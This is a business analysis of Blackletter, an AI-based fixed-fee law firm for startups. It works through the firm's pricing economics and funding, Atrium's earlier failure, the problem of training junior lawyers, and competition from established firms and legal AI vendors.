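Savings on financing rounds can be larger in dollars. *AI-native startup looking to "redesign how a law firm works"* (Rose, 2026) describes a company that needed to raise £1.5 million by the end of the month. Other firms had quoted it £30,000 and eight weeks. Kyra Law, a British firm that works mainly for startups, quoted £10,000. Kyra's co-founder chose the example. Kyra also isn't currently regulated as a law firm, so its costs and client protections may differ from Blackletter's.

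### Profit on a single matter

A firm's profit on a fixed-fee matter is:

Profit = F − (c × h) − s

The firm breaks even when h = (F − s) ÷ c, where h is the number of hours the lawyer works, F is the fee, s is the cost of software and overheads, and c is what an hour of her time costs the firm.

Suppose Blackletter charges $1,600 to handle the scheduling startup's contract with the retailer. An hour of the lawyer's time costs the firm $200, and software and overheads for the job cost $100. All three figures are invented. The firm breaks even if the lawyer spends ($1,600 − $100) ÷ $200, or 7.5 hours, on the contract.

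| Lawyer's hours | Cost of her time | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | $440 | $1,060 |
| 4 | $800 | $700 |
| 7.5 | $1,500 | $0 |
| 10 | $2,000 | −$500 |

Mohler says his lawyers average 2.2 hours per master services agreement, including every round of changes and the occasional call with the other side. At that speed a $1,600 fee is very profitable. He says traditional firms take ten hours. At that pace the same fee loses $500, so they can't match the price for long.

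Negotiations can quickly use up the profit. If the first review takes three hours and each later round takes 1.5, the firm breaks even at 7.5 hours in the fourth round and loses money on a fifth. A few slow contracts can also wipe out most of the profit from the rest. Ten contracts that take four hours each earn a total profit of $7,000. If two of them take 15 hours instead, those two lose $1,500 each and the total falls to $2,600.

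The firm may receive more than its share of difficult contracts. A company with its own lawyer can handle the easy ones and send out those with stubborn counterparties. Mohler says some of General Legal's clients with in-house teams already send it work that nobody on their staff has the expertise to do. A price based on the average contract would be too low for those clients.

General Legal earns a margin of 40% to 50% on each contract, Mohler says. A 40% margin on a $500 fee is $200, not the $300 his interviewer suggested, so the contract costs the firm $300, or about $136 for each of the 2.2 hours. If costs rise in line with hours, the firm loses money once a contract takes more than about 3.7 hours. That leaves much less room for overruns than in the $1,600 example.

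In March 2026, Mohler predicted that lawyers would need only a few minutes per round within six to nine months. If total time fell to 30 minutes, the cost at $136 an hour would be $68 and the margin would be 86%. But competitors can buy the same AI models and cut their prices, and Mohler expects to charge less for some contracts, so clients would probably get much of the saving.

### The cost of idle lawyers and engineers

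The lawyer's hourly cost is $200 only if she is busy. If she costs $300,000 a year in pay and overheads and spends 1,500 hours on clients' work, each of those hours costs $200. If clients send only enough work to fill 750 hours, each hour costs $400. The break-even point on a $1,600 matter then falls from 7.5 hours to 3.75, and a four-hour matter loses $100 instead of earning $700.

Idle time appears to be a real problem for these firms, judging by General Legal's numbers. Mohler says one lawyer can handle 300 to 600 contracts a year, which would bring in $150,000 to $300,000 at $500 each. If 40% of that were profit, only $90,000 to $180,000 would remain for her pay and every other cost. The firm recruits lawyers with at least five years at a large firm or ten in-house, and $90,000 would hardly pay for one. Mohler therefore probably calculates his margin using only the hours a lawyer spends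 on a contract, and the firm's overall margin is lower.

He also expects each lawyer to handle thousands of contracts a year soon, but his hiring plans are more cautious. He wants $10 million in annual revenue with 30 to 40 lawyers. That is $250,000 to $333,000 per lawyer, or roughly 500 to 670 contracts at $500 each.

While a lawyer is idle, almost any paid work is better than none, because the firm pays her salary anyway. A new firm therefore has good reason to offer discounts. General Legal reviewed companies' first contracts free for a time, and Blackletter offers Visible Hands members 10% off. But the full discount comes out of profit. On a $1,600 matter that takes four hours, a 10% discount lowers the firm's profit from $700 to $540, or by 23%.

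Running an AI model on a contract costs little. The top scorer on Harvey's benchmark of legal tasks cost $10.55 per task. The larger expense is the engineers who build the system around the model, and their cost per matter depends on how many matters the firm handles. If Blackletter employs eight engineers at $250,000 each, it spends $2 million a year on them, which is $640 a matter if it handles 3,125 matters a year and $4,000 a matter if it handles 500. The $100 in the profit example does not include engineers' salaries.

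### How long $6 million would last

Suppose Blackletter grows from 11 employees, the number Built In lists, to 20. At the same assumed cost of $250,000 each, the firm would spend $5 million a year, and the $6 million would last a little over 14 months without revenue. To cover that spending at $1,600 a matter, the firm would need 3,125 matters a year, or about 42 from each of the 75 clients it reports.

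At four hours each, 3,125 matters take 12,500 hours a year. The firm would need only nine lawyers to do that work if each worked 1,500 hours. Finding that many matters is harder, because few startups sign 42 contracts a year that need a lawyer.

Two similar firms have published figures that can replace the guess about how much clients buy. When Mohler gave his interview, General Legal had about 110 to 115 clients and annualised revenue of $1 million, or about $9,000 per client. Kyra has more than 150 clients and annualised revenue of over £1 million, or roughly £6,700 per client. Annualised revenue usually means a recent month's sales multiplied by 12, so neither firm had necessarily earned that much in a year.

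At $9,000 per client, Blackletter's 75 clients would bring in $675,000 a year, and the $6 million would last nearly 17 months instead of 14. Covering $5 million a year in spending would take about 555 clients. Blackletter may earn more per client because it also handles financings and mergers. At Kyra's price, one financing brings in more than several contract reviews, but a startup might need a financing only every year or two.

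Cutting prices further might not bring in enough clients. Stephen Candelmo founded Paralex, an AI-based firm for small businesses, expecting demand to follow if he charged a tenth of the usual price. According to Runyon's *Lessons learned from an AI-first law firm* (2026), he found that many owners don't want a lawyer at any price and that some consider a free chatbot good enough. Blackletter's market is easier in one respect, because a startup's investors and large customers usually insist on proper contracts.

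Kyra is a cheaper version of such a firm. Its three founders fund it themselves, and it employs three full-time lawyers and one part-time. Its AI drafts legal documents and handles administration such as onboarding and invoicing. With revenue of about £285,000 per employed lawyer, Kyra may already cover its costs, though Rose doesn't give a profit figure. Blackletter's larger budget makes sense only if its own software eventually lets each lawyer handle far more work than a lawyer at a firm like Kyra can.

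### Which work suits a fixed fee

A fixed fee works best when the firm can predict the hours. LexisNexis (2025) recommends it for well-defined work such as standard contracts, and suggests a separate price for each stage of a complex transaction. For moderately uncertain work, it describes billing by the hour against a target, with the firm and client sharing any saving or overrun.

Blackletter's services range from very predictable to hardly predictable at all. The prices below are suggestions, not Blackletter's terms.

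| Work | What could make it take longer | Suitable price |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement, offer letter or option grant | Very little | Fixed fee |
| Sales or supplier contract | A stubborn lawyer on the other side | Fixed fee with a limit on rounds |
| Financing round | Several investors, or mistakes in old share records | Fixed fee based on stated assumptions |
| Employee's departure | The employee threatens to sue | Fixed fee for the agreement, separate price for a dispute |
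| Merger | Problems in the documents, or a change to the deal | Separate price for each stage |

Mohler prices unusual work separately too. General Legal has handled a few small sales of a startup's assets and charged more than $500 for them.

A client needs to know what work a fixed price covers. General Legal's $500 covers every round until signature, including negotiation calls with the other side, according to Artificial Lawyer's *NewMod General Legal Hits $11.5m Funding in 3 Months* (2026). Moritz offers in-house teams unlimited revisions for roughly $500 to $1,000 a contract. Tokmakov charges $1,000, plus $300 an hour for an extended negotiation among several parties, according to Terms.Law. He agrees the extra charge with the client beforehand, and ten hours of such negotiation would bring the total to $4,000.

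A limit on rounds reduces the lawyer's temptation to give in early, but the client pays for the extra rounds if the other side is difficult. For the scheduling startup's contract, a sensible quote might cover one 30-page agreement, four rounds and one call, and exclude advice on insurance. It should also state the price of a fifth round. LexisNexis recommends a change-order clause, which sets out how the firm and client agree on a new price when the job changes. The firm should use it before doing the extra work, while the client can still refuse.

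### What "outcome-based" could mean

Riehl describes Blackletter's pricing as both outcome-based and fixed-fee. The combination could describe three arrangements:

- **A price for finished work.** The client pays $1,600 for a reviewed contract, whether or not the retailer signs it.
- **A price based on value.** The firm charges more for work that is worth more to the client, even if it takes the same time.
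- **A success fee.** The client pays only if the deal closes, or pays more if it does.

Blackletter almost certainly uses "outcome-based" to mean a price for finished work, since it quotes a fixed price when the client submits the task. LexisNexis similarly counts ordinary fixed fees among arrangements that "price the outcome". For this kind of work, "outcome-based" means the same thing as "fixed-fee".

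Value could still influence the quote. *What Comes After the Billable Hour?* (Pasternak, 2026) reports that Ken Callander, who used to run legal operations at Uber, wants law firms to charge for value instead of time. A founder might pay $1,600 to secure a contract worth $60,000 a year but refuse to pay that for a $2,000 contract with the same clauses. However, the low-value contract can take just as much work, so a firm that prices by value may have to turn away small jobs.

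A success fee, owed only if the financing closes, would create a much bigger conflict of interest. If 80% of financings close, a firm that normally charges $10,000 would have to charge $12,500 for each one that closes to bring in the same revenue. The firm would then lose the whole fee if a founder took its lawyer's advice to walk away from a bad investor. A client offered "outcome-based" pricing has reason to ask whether she owes anything if the deal fails.

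### How Atrium failed

Atrium is the closest precedent for Blackletter. Justin Kan, a co-founder of the video streaming service Twitch, launched it in 2017 with a former partner at the law firm Orrick and a legal technology entrepreneur. It began with 17 lawyers and planned to automate much of the paperwork for startup financings and charge a flat fee, according to Bloomberg Law's *Silicon Valley Big Wig Targets the Legal Market*.

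Atrium consisted of a law firm and a separate technology company that built the software and ran operations and marketing, LawNext (2020) reports. The technology company raised about $10 million in 2017 and $65 million a year later, in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In total it raised more than 12 times as much as Blackletter.

By September 2019, Atrium had more than 400 clients but hadn't made a profit. It had about 170 employees, including 30 lawyers, whom it paid the standard salaries of large firms. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Twitch Co-Founder's New Startup Rents Lawyers to Other Startups* (2019) describes Atrium's new memberships, which cost $500 or $1,500 a month and included an hour or two of general advice. Work on a Series A, a startup's first large round after its seed round, started at $30,000. If the deal became more complicated, Atrium paid for the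 extra work.

By a rough calculation, Atrium was far from making a profit. If the average employee cost $150,000 (an assumed figure), Atrium spent $25.5 million a year on staff. If all 400 clients had bought the $1,500 monthly membership, they would have paid $7.2 million a year. To cover the rest, Atrium would have needed about 610 financings a year at $30,000 each, more than one per client.

In January 2020, Atrium laid off most of its legal staff and tried to become a network of professional services for founders. It closed the technology company in March and laid off roughly 100 more people. The law firm survived with about five staff and kept its core clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *Atrium Law to Continue as Small Firm After Tech Business Closes* (2020). Michel Narganes, one of the firm's two remaining partners, said the technology business had stopped making sense to its investors.

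Kan later explained Atrium's failure by writing "Don't build a services company," arguing that managing everyone is more work and the reward isn't there, according to Global Legal Post's *'Don't build a services company'*. He also thought Atrium should have changed its business model more quickly and moved sooner to a "flat rate hourly model". That would have made clients pay for overruns, so Kan had come to regret part of the fixed-fee idea.

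In 2021, Kan added that Atrium had hired too many people before it had a product that clients clearly wanted, and had never decided whether it served lawyers or their clients. He also admitted to having no real interest in legal technology, NDTV reports. Kan wrote that Atrium had lost $75 million in 36 months. That may overstate the loss, because he had said when Atrium closed that it would return some of the money to investors, according to Legal Cheek's *Legal software specialist Atrium lays off all 100 employees* (2020).

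### What has changed since Atrium

The software is far better than Atrium's was. Kan said that Atrium could complete a financing in about five fewer hours than an ordinary firm. If a $30,000 financing took 50 hours at $600 an hour (assumed figures), the software saved a tenth of the work. Mohler reports saving about six to eight hours on a contract that used to take eight to ten. Even if he exaggerates and the saving is only half the hours, a firm has room to cut its price and still make a profit, while Atrium had very little room to do so.

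PointOne's *A Blueprint for the AI Law Firm* argues that Atrium had the right idea too early, because AI couldn't yet make legal work much cheaper. PointOne, which sells software to law firms, also thinks Atrium was wrong to spend so much building its own software from scratch. Blackletter can avoid part of that cost by using other companies' AI models, but it still plans to spend some of its $6 million on its own system.

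Building a law firm and a software company at once is still hard. An Atrium partner called it "incredibly challenging" in 2018 (Strom, 2020, *Atrium Law's Pivot Puts $75M Into Legal Disruption Perspective*). Liam Brown, whose company Elevate runs both, told Strom that it is difficult to do so without running out of money. Clearspire, an earlier company with almost the same structure, opened in 2010 and closed after four years.

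Low prices also make early demand hard to interpret. After Atrium dropped most of its lawyers, Above the Law (2020) questioned whether clients who had come for "underpriced attorney services" would stay for the software. It is similarly unclear how many of Blackletter's 75 clients would stay if the firm charged enough to cover its engineers. Its clients' finances are another risk. Startups need fewer lawyers when venture funding falls, so a firm that depends on them would lose work just as it needed to raise more money itself.

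With 11 employees instead of 170, Blackletter can still change its prices or drop a service without laying off a hundred people. It would lose some of that freedom if it hired ahead of demand.

### Why these firms hire experienced lawyers

In its advertisement for a commercial lawyer, Blackletter asks for four to ten years' experience at a leading law firm or in-house. Its competitors recruit similar people. General Legal looks for lawyers in their fifth to eighth year at a large firm, or with ten or more years in-house. Moritz and Kyra also rely on senior lawyers. Crosby's chief executive told Stanford Law School that it recruits about 60% of its lawyers from law firms and 40% from in-house teams.

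These firms need lawyers who can approve work alone. In a hypothetical example, a junior lawyer who costs $120 an hour takes six hours to review a contract without AI. A senior lawyer at $200 an hour then spends 1.5 hours checking it, which brings the total to $1,020. An experienced lawyer with good software does the whole job in three hours for $600. A firm that bills by the hour can charge the client for both lawyers, but a fixed-fee firm has to absorb the extra $420.

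The gap nearly disappears if the junior has the software too. If she finishes in three hours and the senior lawyer still needs 1.5 hours to check her work, the total is $660. The stronger objection to hiring her is that she may not notice when the AI has left something out. The senior lawyer might then have to review the contract from the beginning, and the firm would pay for the same work twice.

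Experienced lawyers are expensive to attract. General Legal pays less than large firms, Mohler says, but offers shares and shorter hours. Its lawyers can stop at 5 p.m. because a colleague can take over the next round of a negotiation, using the AI system's record of what has happened so far. This also reduces idle time, since any available lawyer can take the next contract. But the client may prefer one lawyer throughout, and a colleague who relies on the record can miss something said on a call.

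### Who trains the next generation

Large firms have traditionally trained junior lawyers on routine work, such as reviewing contracts, and charged clients for much of the time. Firms like Blackletter automate that work and hire lawyers trained at other firms. This does little harm while the new firms are tiny, but it becomes a problem if they grow or if large firms also stop hiring beginners.

Law360's *Law Grad Employment Remains High As BigLaw Drives Hires* reports that American law graduates from the class of 2025 had near-record employment, and that large firms hired more of them than any other type of employer. But large American firms usually choose recruits through summer programmes a year or more before they graduate, so these figures mostly reflect decisions from 2023 and 2024 rather than how firms responded to the much better AI of 2026.

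More recent reports point to cuts. MinterEllison became the first major Australian firm to acknowledge that AI was reducing its graduate hiring, according to LawFuel's *MinterEllison Slashing Graduate Jobs* (2026). The headline of LawFuel's *BigLaw Is Hiring Engineers While Cutting Junior Lawyers* (2026) describes a wider shift, and the article cites Cooley, a large firm known for startup work, which was recruiting for 14 technology positions. *The Law Graduate Reality Check Shows Record Numbers, Fewer Jobs* (Hall, 2026) contrasts strong official statistics with graduates' gloomier accounts. These are early signs from individual firms and don't establish an industry-wide decline.

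Some lawyers expect the opposite. Bloomberg Law's *AI Won't Replace Junior Lawyers. It Will Give Them Better Work* (2026) argues that AI will lower the cost of legal services and so create more work, including for the most junior lawyers. This could happen if many companies that now sign contracts without advice start paying for it. But lower prices create jobs for juniors only if firms give them some of the new work, and the firms with the lowest prices mostly don't hire juniors.

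Large firms can afford to experiment with training. Ropes & Gray gives junior lawyers 400 hours to learn AI, according to LawFuel's *Ropes & Gray Gives Juniors 400 Hours to Learn AI* (2026). That is roughly a fifth of what such firms usually expect a lawyer to bill in a year. Morrison Foerster will recruit two first-year law students in summer 2027 to help build AI tools, according to its *MoFo Prepares Future Attys With New AI Summer Program* (2026). But learning to use AI doesn't replace learning to judge a contract, and a program for two students is a very small start.

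Candelmo worries that a junior lawyer working quickly will trust AI output that looks complete, with no senior colleague to explain what is missing. He suggests a second AI tool that reviews the work and comments on it as a partner would. This could help with common mistakes, but if both tools overlook the same missing clause, the junior lawyer will wrongly conclude that the contract was fine.

Blackletter's records could help it train people better than that. A junior lawyer could mark up an old contract without AI, then compare her version with the one an experienced colleague sent out and ask about the differences. The firm would first have to get the client's permission or remove confidential details. If a senior lawyer spent two hours a week on this training, it would cost $19,200 over 48 weeks at $200 an hour, about the profit on 27 four-hour matters in the $1,600 example.

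Blackletter predicts in its advertisement that the most impactful law firm in the world ten years from now will be one founded in 2026. In 2036, the lawyers with four to ten years' experience will be those who start work between 2026 and 2032. Blackletter therefore benefits if someone trains them, but it has little reason to pay for the training alone, because a lawyer it has trained for three years can leave for a competitor that spent nothing on that training.

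## Winning clients from established firms, software sellers and other new firms

A startup that needs a contract reviewed or a funding round closed can hire an established law firm, hire a new firm such as Blackletter, or have its own staff do the work with AI software. Many startups will do all of these at different times, so Blackletter has to compete for each new matter even after it has won a client.

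### A startup's choices

| | Established firm | New AI-based firm | AI software and own staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a contract review | Often thousands of dollars at a large firm | About $500 to $1,500 where firms publish prices | A subscription and staff time |
| Speed | Often days | An hour to a day | Minutes, plus staff time |
| Who answers for bad advice | The firm and its insurer | The firm and its insurer, usually with fewer assets behind them | Usually the startup itself |
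| Expertise | Specialists in many fields | A few experienced lawyers in a few fields | Whatever the staff can judge for themselves |

Hiring a lawyer makes sense if her fee is lower than the loss she is likely to prevent. Under the retailer's draft contract, the scheduling startup could owe $300,000 on an ordinary claim. At an assumed fee of $1,600, a lawyer is worth hiring if she lowers the chance of that loss by a little over half a percentage point. If the most the startup could lose on a contract were $10,000, she would have to lower the chance of that loss by 16 percentage points to justify the same fee, and software would probably be good enough.

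A startup that uses software relies on the employee who runs it. An AI model may mark up a contract about as well as a lawyer would, but a head of sales is less likely to notice what it missed, and the startup usually bears the loss. A law firm, established or new, is liable for negligent advice. Talairis, the Seattle firm for startups, tells clients that the partner named on their engagement is liable for the work. Blackletter's clients could also ask for the name of the lawyer liable for theirs.

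All of these firms charge more for funding rounds than for contracts. A law firm can charge $20,000 to $25,000 or more for a seed financing, according to LeanLaw, which sells billing software to law firms. Moritz's prices start at about $2,500, though that is probably for simple deals on standard forms. Blackletter's speed also matters less in a funding round, because a 24-hour turnaround can't make the investors' lawyers reply sooner.

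Established firms' clearest advantage is expertise. Cooley has nearly 1,400 lawyers and works with more than 7,000 fast-growing private companies, according to Cooley (2026). If a financing reveals that a former contractor still owns part of a startup's code, a lawyer at a large firm can ask a colleague who specialises in intellectual property. Blackletter, with 11 employees, might have to bring in another firm, and the fixed price Blackletter charges might not cover the cost.

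Blackletter is best placed to win work on contracts and early financings where a mistake would be expensive but the legal questions are familiar. As software improves, startups may handle more simple contracts themselves, and as they grow, they may take their largest deals to firms like Cooley.

### How established firms compete for startups

Fixed fees for startups are older than Blackletter. Osler, a large Canadian firm, lists Cohere, Rosenbluth's former employer, among the graduates of its fixed-fee startup programme. Osler may not be the firm that disappointed Rosenbluth when he was a client at Cohere, since growing companies often use several law firms.

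BLG, another large Canadian firm, offers fixed-fee work through BLG Beyond CoFound. It also provides "fractional" general counsel, experienced lawyers who work part-time as a company's in-house counsel. More than 100 startups and funds have used this service, compared with Blackletter's 75 clients. A fractional general counsel also probably knows her clients better than a lawyer who has reviewed one contract for each.

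Some firms also let startups pay later. Perkins Coie, a large American firm, advises founders to ask about deferred payment, discounted hourly rates and caps on the bill for common tasks. A founder with little cash may prefer a $10,000 bill due after her funding round closes to a $5,000 bill due now. Large firms can wait for the money because they have other clients who are paying. Blackletter could also defer its bills, but it would use up its $6 million faster.

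LeanLaw writes that 84% of law firms offer some alternative to hourly billing, though that could include firms that do so only once a year. Ambrogi (2026) reports in *Reports of the Billable Hour's Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated, 8am Data Finds* that small and midsized firms that bill only by the hour outnumber those that charge only flat fees by nearly five to one. Flat fees also became less common over the past year. Blackletter is unusual mainly because it offers only fixed fees.

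In June 2026, Cooley responded to AI by launching its own tool, Cooley GO Lab, for the summer group of startups at the accelerator Y Combinator. Founders can upload a confidentiality or contractor agreement and see how its terms compare with common market terms. They can also ask an AI agent about their own documents and use Cooley's standard forms. The tool runs on software from the legal AI company Legora, which Y Combinator also backed.

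Cooley GO Lab doesn't provide legal advice or make its users clients of Cooley, so a founder who relies on it has no lawyer to hold responsible, and her questions to it may not be privileged. The tool could still hurt Blackletter, because small agreements are a cheap way for a new law firm to meet founders. Cooley can afford to help with them at little or no charge if some of those founders later hire it for a financing or a sale.

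### Rosenbluth's case for being the law firm

Rosenbluth argued to Riehl that hourly billing leaves lawyers "disincentivized" from using AI fully, so they may buy good software and make little use of it. On this view, a company with good legal software should become a law firm instead of selling it to lawyers who don't want to work faster.

Andreessen Horowitz made much the same argument when it backed Atrium, writing that law firms that earn their revenue by the hour "lack an incentive to vastly improve efficiency". Atrium failed anyway, mostly because it spent too much and its software saved too little time. Even if hourly billing does discourage efficiency, that may not be enough for a new firm to succeed.

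There is also more money in legal services than in legal software. Legal work is roughly a trillion-dollar industry, and only about 4% of that, or $40 billion, goes on software, according to *We just raised another $550 million*, a letter by Legora's chief executive (Junestrand, 2026). But a law firm has to pay lawyers to do the work, while a software company can add customers without hiring a lawyer for each one.

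### What Harvey and Legora's growth shows

Most large law firms still bill mainly by the hour, but they are clearly willing to buy AI. Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, has more than 3,000 customers, including 80% of the 100 largest law firms, and over $400 million in annual recurring revenue, according to *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026). Legora, another seller, has more than 2,400 customers and over $200 million in recurring revenue. It raised $550 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $8.8 billion.

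Rosenbluth could reply that firms can buy software without using it fully. Harvey's average customer pays about $133,000 a year, less than a large American firm pays a first-year lawyer. That is a modest sum for a tool meant to change how a firm works, though some of those customers are small, so the average doesn't show what a large firm spends.

Legora's figures are better evidence of use because it was among the first legal AI companies to let customers pay according to how much they use the product. Junestrand also writes that daily users spend more than two hours a day on it. That figure leaves out the lawyers Rosenbluth is talking about, who have access but rarely open it.

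Hourly firms have reasons to use AI that his argument leaves out. Clients are pressing lawyers to adopt it, according to a survey by the legal software company DISCO, reported in *Clients pressure firm and in-house lawyers to adopt legal AI* (Carolino, 2026). If AI saves six hours of a ten-hour job, an hourly firm that uses it loses six hours of fees, but a firm that refuses loses all ten if the client goes elsewhere.

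Some large firms are giving up billable time to develop AI. A&O Shearman, which has roots in London and New York, has committed $1.1 billion to AI, mostly in lawyers' time, according to LawFuel's *A&O Shearman's $1.1bn AI Bet Is Paid Mostly in Billable Hours* (2026). The real cost is lower if some of those lawyers would otherwise have been idle. Even so, a firm trying to protect its billable hours would be unlikely to use them this way.

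Lawhive, a British company that does legal work for individuals and small businesses, sold automation software to small law firms before becoming a law firm itself. Many of those firms were reluctant to buy. Lawhive's chief executive, Pierre Proner, says lawyers feared that spending less time on a case would make their fees harder to justify, even though many of the firms already charged fixed fees (Kahn, 2026, *Lawhive, a startup using AI to reimagine the general practice law firm*).

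This supports Rosenbluth's conclusion but weakens his explanation. If lawyers on fixed fees resisted the software too, hourly billing can't be the only obstacle. Habit, doubts about quality and worry about what clients will think probably also matter. Some lawyers who join Blackletter may bring the same habits and concerns.

### Whether clients' bills have fallen

Rosenbluth's complaint has better support if he means that clients haven't gained much from their lawyers' use of AI. Everlaw, a legal software company, helped survey 657 in-house legal professionals in 30 countries in 2025. About 20% said their outside lawyers' use of AI had brought faster work, and 13% had seen fewer billable hours for specific tasks, according to Law360's *In-House Teams Increasing GenAI Use, Relying Less On Firms*. Only 7% reported lower total costs.

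In the same survey, 59% didn't know whether their law firms were using generative AI, so some may have saved money without knowing why. The survey also predates the much better tools of 2026. But revenue at large American firms still rose by an average of 12.4% in the first half of 2026, according to LawFuel's *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026* (2026). Law360's *Firm Revenue Climbs 12.4% In First Half Of 2026* credits record gains in billing rates for part of the strong start to the year.

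Higher rates can cancel out the hours that AI saves. If a ten-hour job at $500 an hour becomes an eight-hour job at $600, the bill falls from $5,000 to $4,800, a saving the client may not notice. Total revenue can't show how often this happens, because it also rises when clients buy more work. Still, these figures give no sign that AI has made large firms cheaper.

Established firms' high bills let Blackletter compete on price, but perhaps only temporarily. An established firm that already uses AI and has kept the savings can afford to cut its prices for startups if it starts losing them as clients. In the Everlaw survey, 61% of respondents said they were likely to push for changes in how firms price their work. Rosenbluth told Riehl that his team expects Blackletter to pressure the rest of the sector to innovate. If it does, the gap between Blackletter's prices and everyone else's will shrink.

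### AI companies that sell directly to lawyers and clients

Ambrogi reports that four large AI companies introduced legal products within five months. Anthropic released Claude for Legal in May 2026, Google followed in August and OpenAI in September, and Microsoft launched Copilot for Legal on 15 October. All four products combine skills for legal tasks with connections to software that lawyers already use.

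Microsoft has an advantage because lawyers already negotiate contracts in Word. Copilot for Legal can check an agreement against a playbook, insert its suggestions as ordinary tracked changes and draft from documents a customer has approved before. A lawyer at Microsoft said the tool can often cut a first review that might take him an hour to several minutes. BlackletterOS would do many of the same things with the scheduling startup's contract, and any startup or rival law firm that subscribes to Copilot can now do them too.

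Microsoft's early results suggest that users still need legal judgement. Between April and October, more than 1,800 people used an earlier version to make nearly 100,000 edits. That is only about 55 each, so many were probably trying it out. They kept about seven edits in ten. A lawyer can usually tell which edits to reject, but a founder working alone may accept them all.

Cheaper general tools reduce the value of a firm's own software. Suppose BlackletterOS saves a lawyer half an hour per matter compared with Copilot, which is worth $100 at $200 an hour. Over the 3,125 matters a year in the earlier example, that comes to $312,500, while the eight engineers cost $2 million. The system would have to save more than three hours per matter to cover their pay, which is unlikely when the whole matter takes four.

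This leaves out benefits such as fewer errors, or clients who come because the service is easier to use. It also assumes that all eight engineers work on features that compete with Copilot. Blackletter could instead buy contract review from a large AI company and have a few engineers build what Microsoft doesn't sell, such as instant quotes and a record of each client's decisions. Junestrand makes a similar choice at Legora. He writes that when every serious company uses the same leading models, "the models stop being the difference".

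Fortune (2025) reports that some AI companies have opened their own law firms, including Eudia, which aims to end the billable hour. Harvey and Legora are less likely to do so, because they would compete with the law firms that buy their software. That gives Blackletter some protection from the two richest specialists in its field, although both already sell software to the firms it competes with.

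The two businesses also differ less than Rosenbluth suggests. Legora has more lawyers than software engineers, and more than 150 former lawyers work with customers' teams on difficult matters. A software company can send people to help lawyers use its product fully, which is expensive but doesn't require it to become a law firm.

### How Blackletter's funding compares

Four other new legal businesses give some idea of the scale of investment. Norm Ai, a New York company, raised $120 million at a $1.2 billion valuation. It runs an affiliated law firm, Norm Law, where senior lawyers supervise AI agents and charge by outcome (Dina, *Norm Ai raises $120M at a $1.2B valuation*, 2026). Manifest OS, which raised funds at a $750 million valuation, sells AI software to lawyers and also wants to end the billable hour (Bloomberg Law, *AI Legal Firm Manifest OS Raises Funds at $750 Million Value*, 2026).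 Lawhive and Alecto serve consumers.

| Business | Clients served | Latest round | Date | Reported revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm Ai and Norm Law | Clients that need outside counsel | $120 million, Series C | July 2026 | None found |
| Manifest OS | Lawyers who use its software | $60 million, Series A | April 2026 | None found |
| Lawhive | Individuals and small businesses in Britain and the US | $60 million, Series B | February 2026 | Over $35 million a year |
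| Alecto | People buying and selling homes in Britain | $20 million, seed | November 2026 | $8 million annualised |
| Blackletter | Startups, growing companies and their investors | $6 million, seed | November 2026 | None found |

Blackletter's round is the smallest, but Norm Ai, Manifest OS and Lawhive were at later stages, when companies usually raise more. Alecto is the fairest comparison because it also raised a seed round in November. Alecto raised more than three times as much as Blackletter, and had reached the revenue in the table within its first eight months of trading, according to Young.

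The amount a company has raised shows how much investors were willing to risk, but it is weak evidence of whether clients like the service or whether it makes money. Atrium had raised about $75 million when it closed. Norm Ai has raised more than $260 million, but some of that pays for software, so the total doesn't show how much money a law firm needs.

Revenue is better evidence of demand, though it can also mislead. About 500 lawyers work through Lawhive, so its $35 million in revenue is around $70,000 per lawyer. Many may work there part-time, and much of that money probably goes to their pay. Alecto grew from three people to 85 between January and November. Its revenue is about $94,000 per person, which has to cover pay, software, insurance and a London office. Either company could be growing quickly while losing money on its work.

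These two companies also do not show that startups want what Blackletter sells. A family buying a house may need a lawyer once in ten years, and will probably choose one by price or on an estate agent's advice. A startup may need one every month, so Blackletter can earn more from each client that stays.

### What could keep clients at Blackletter

Blackletter's memory of past matters should become more useful the longer a client stays. After 50 contracts for a startup, that memory could include which liability caps the startup accepts and who has to approve an exception. But other companies sell the same kind of tool. Harvey has announced a feature that keeps a firm's drafting habits and details of its matters, according to *Harvey Moves To Institutionalize Legal Know-How With New "Memory" Tool*. Microsoft's Copilot can also draw on a company's own files and standards, so the startup could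 keep its own memory and use it with any lawyer.

A competitor can copy Blackletter's software more easily than the information stored in it. But a client that leaves can generally take its file, and a new firm's AI could read 50 signed contracts in minutes. The AI could work out what the client had agreed to, but often not why. For example, the contracts wouldn't show that the client accepted a $1 million cap only because it had insurance that year. Blackletter's notes on such decisions, if its lawyers write them, are therefore harder to replace than its templates.

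Blackletter's cross-border service is harder for some competitors to match. A Toronto startup that sells to American customers and raises money in New York could use Blackletter for both, instead of paying two firms to learn about its business. Cooley has 19 offices in the United States, Asia and Europe but none in Canada, and BLG aims its startup service at Canadian companies. To offer the same service, a new American firm would need lawyers licensed in Ontario and an ownership structure that Ontario's regulator accepts. Osler, however, already has an office in New York.

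Blackletter may also be too small to offer the full service in both countries. It would need six lawyers if each country had one for corporate work, financings and mergers, one for commercial contracts and one for employment. The firm probably has at most seven people, including its programmers. A client could easily find that the only Canadian employment lawyer was on holiday, or that Blackletter hadn't hired one yet.

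Blackletter's lawyers may be the strongest reason for clients to stay. A founder who has been through a difficult financing with a good lawyer is unlikely to leave her to save $300 on the next contract. Competitors can't copy that relationship, but they could win the client by hiring the lawyer. New York's professional rules don't let a firm bar departing lawyers from practising elsewhere, and clients are free to follow them. Blackletter gives its lawyers a reason to stay by offering them equity. It could also introduce each client to a second lawyer early on, although the fixed fee would have to cover the extra time.
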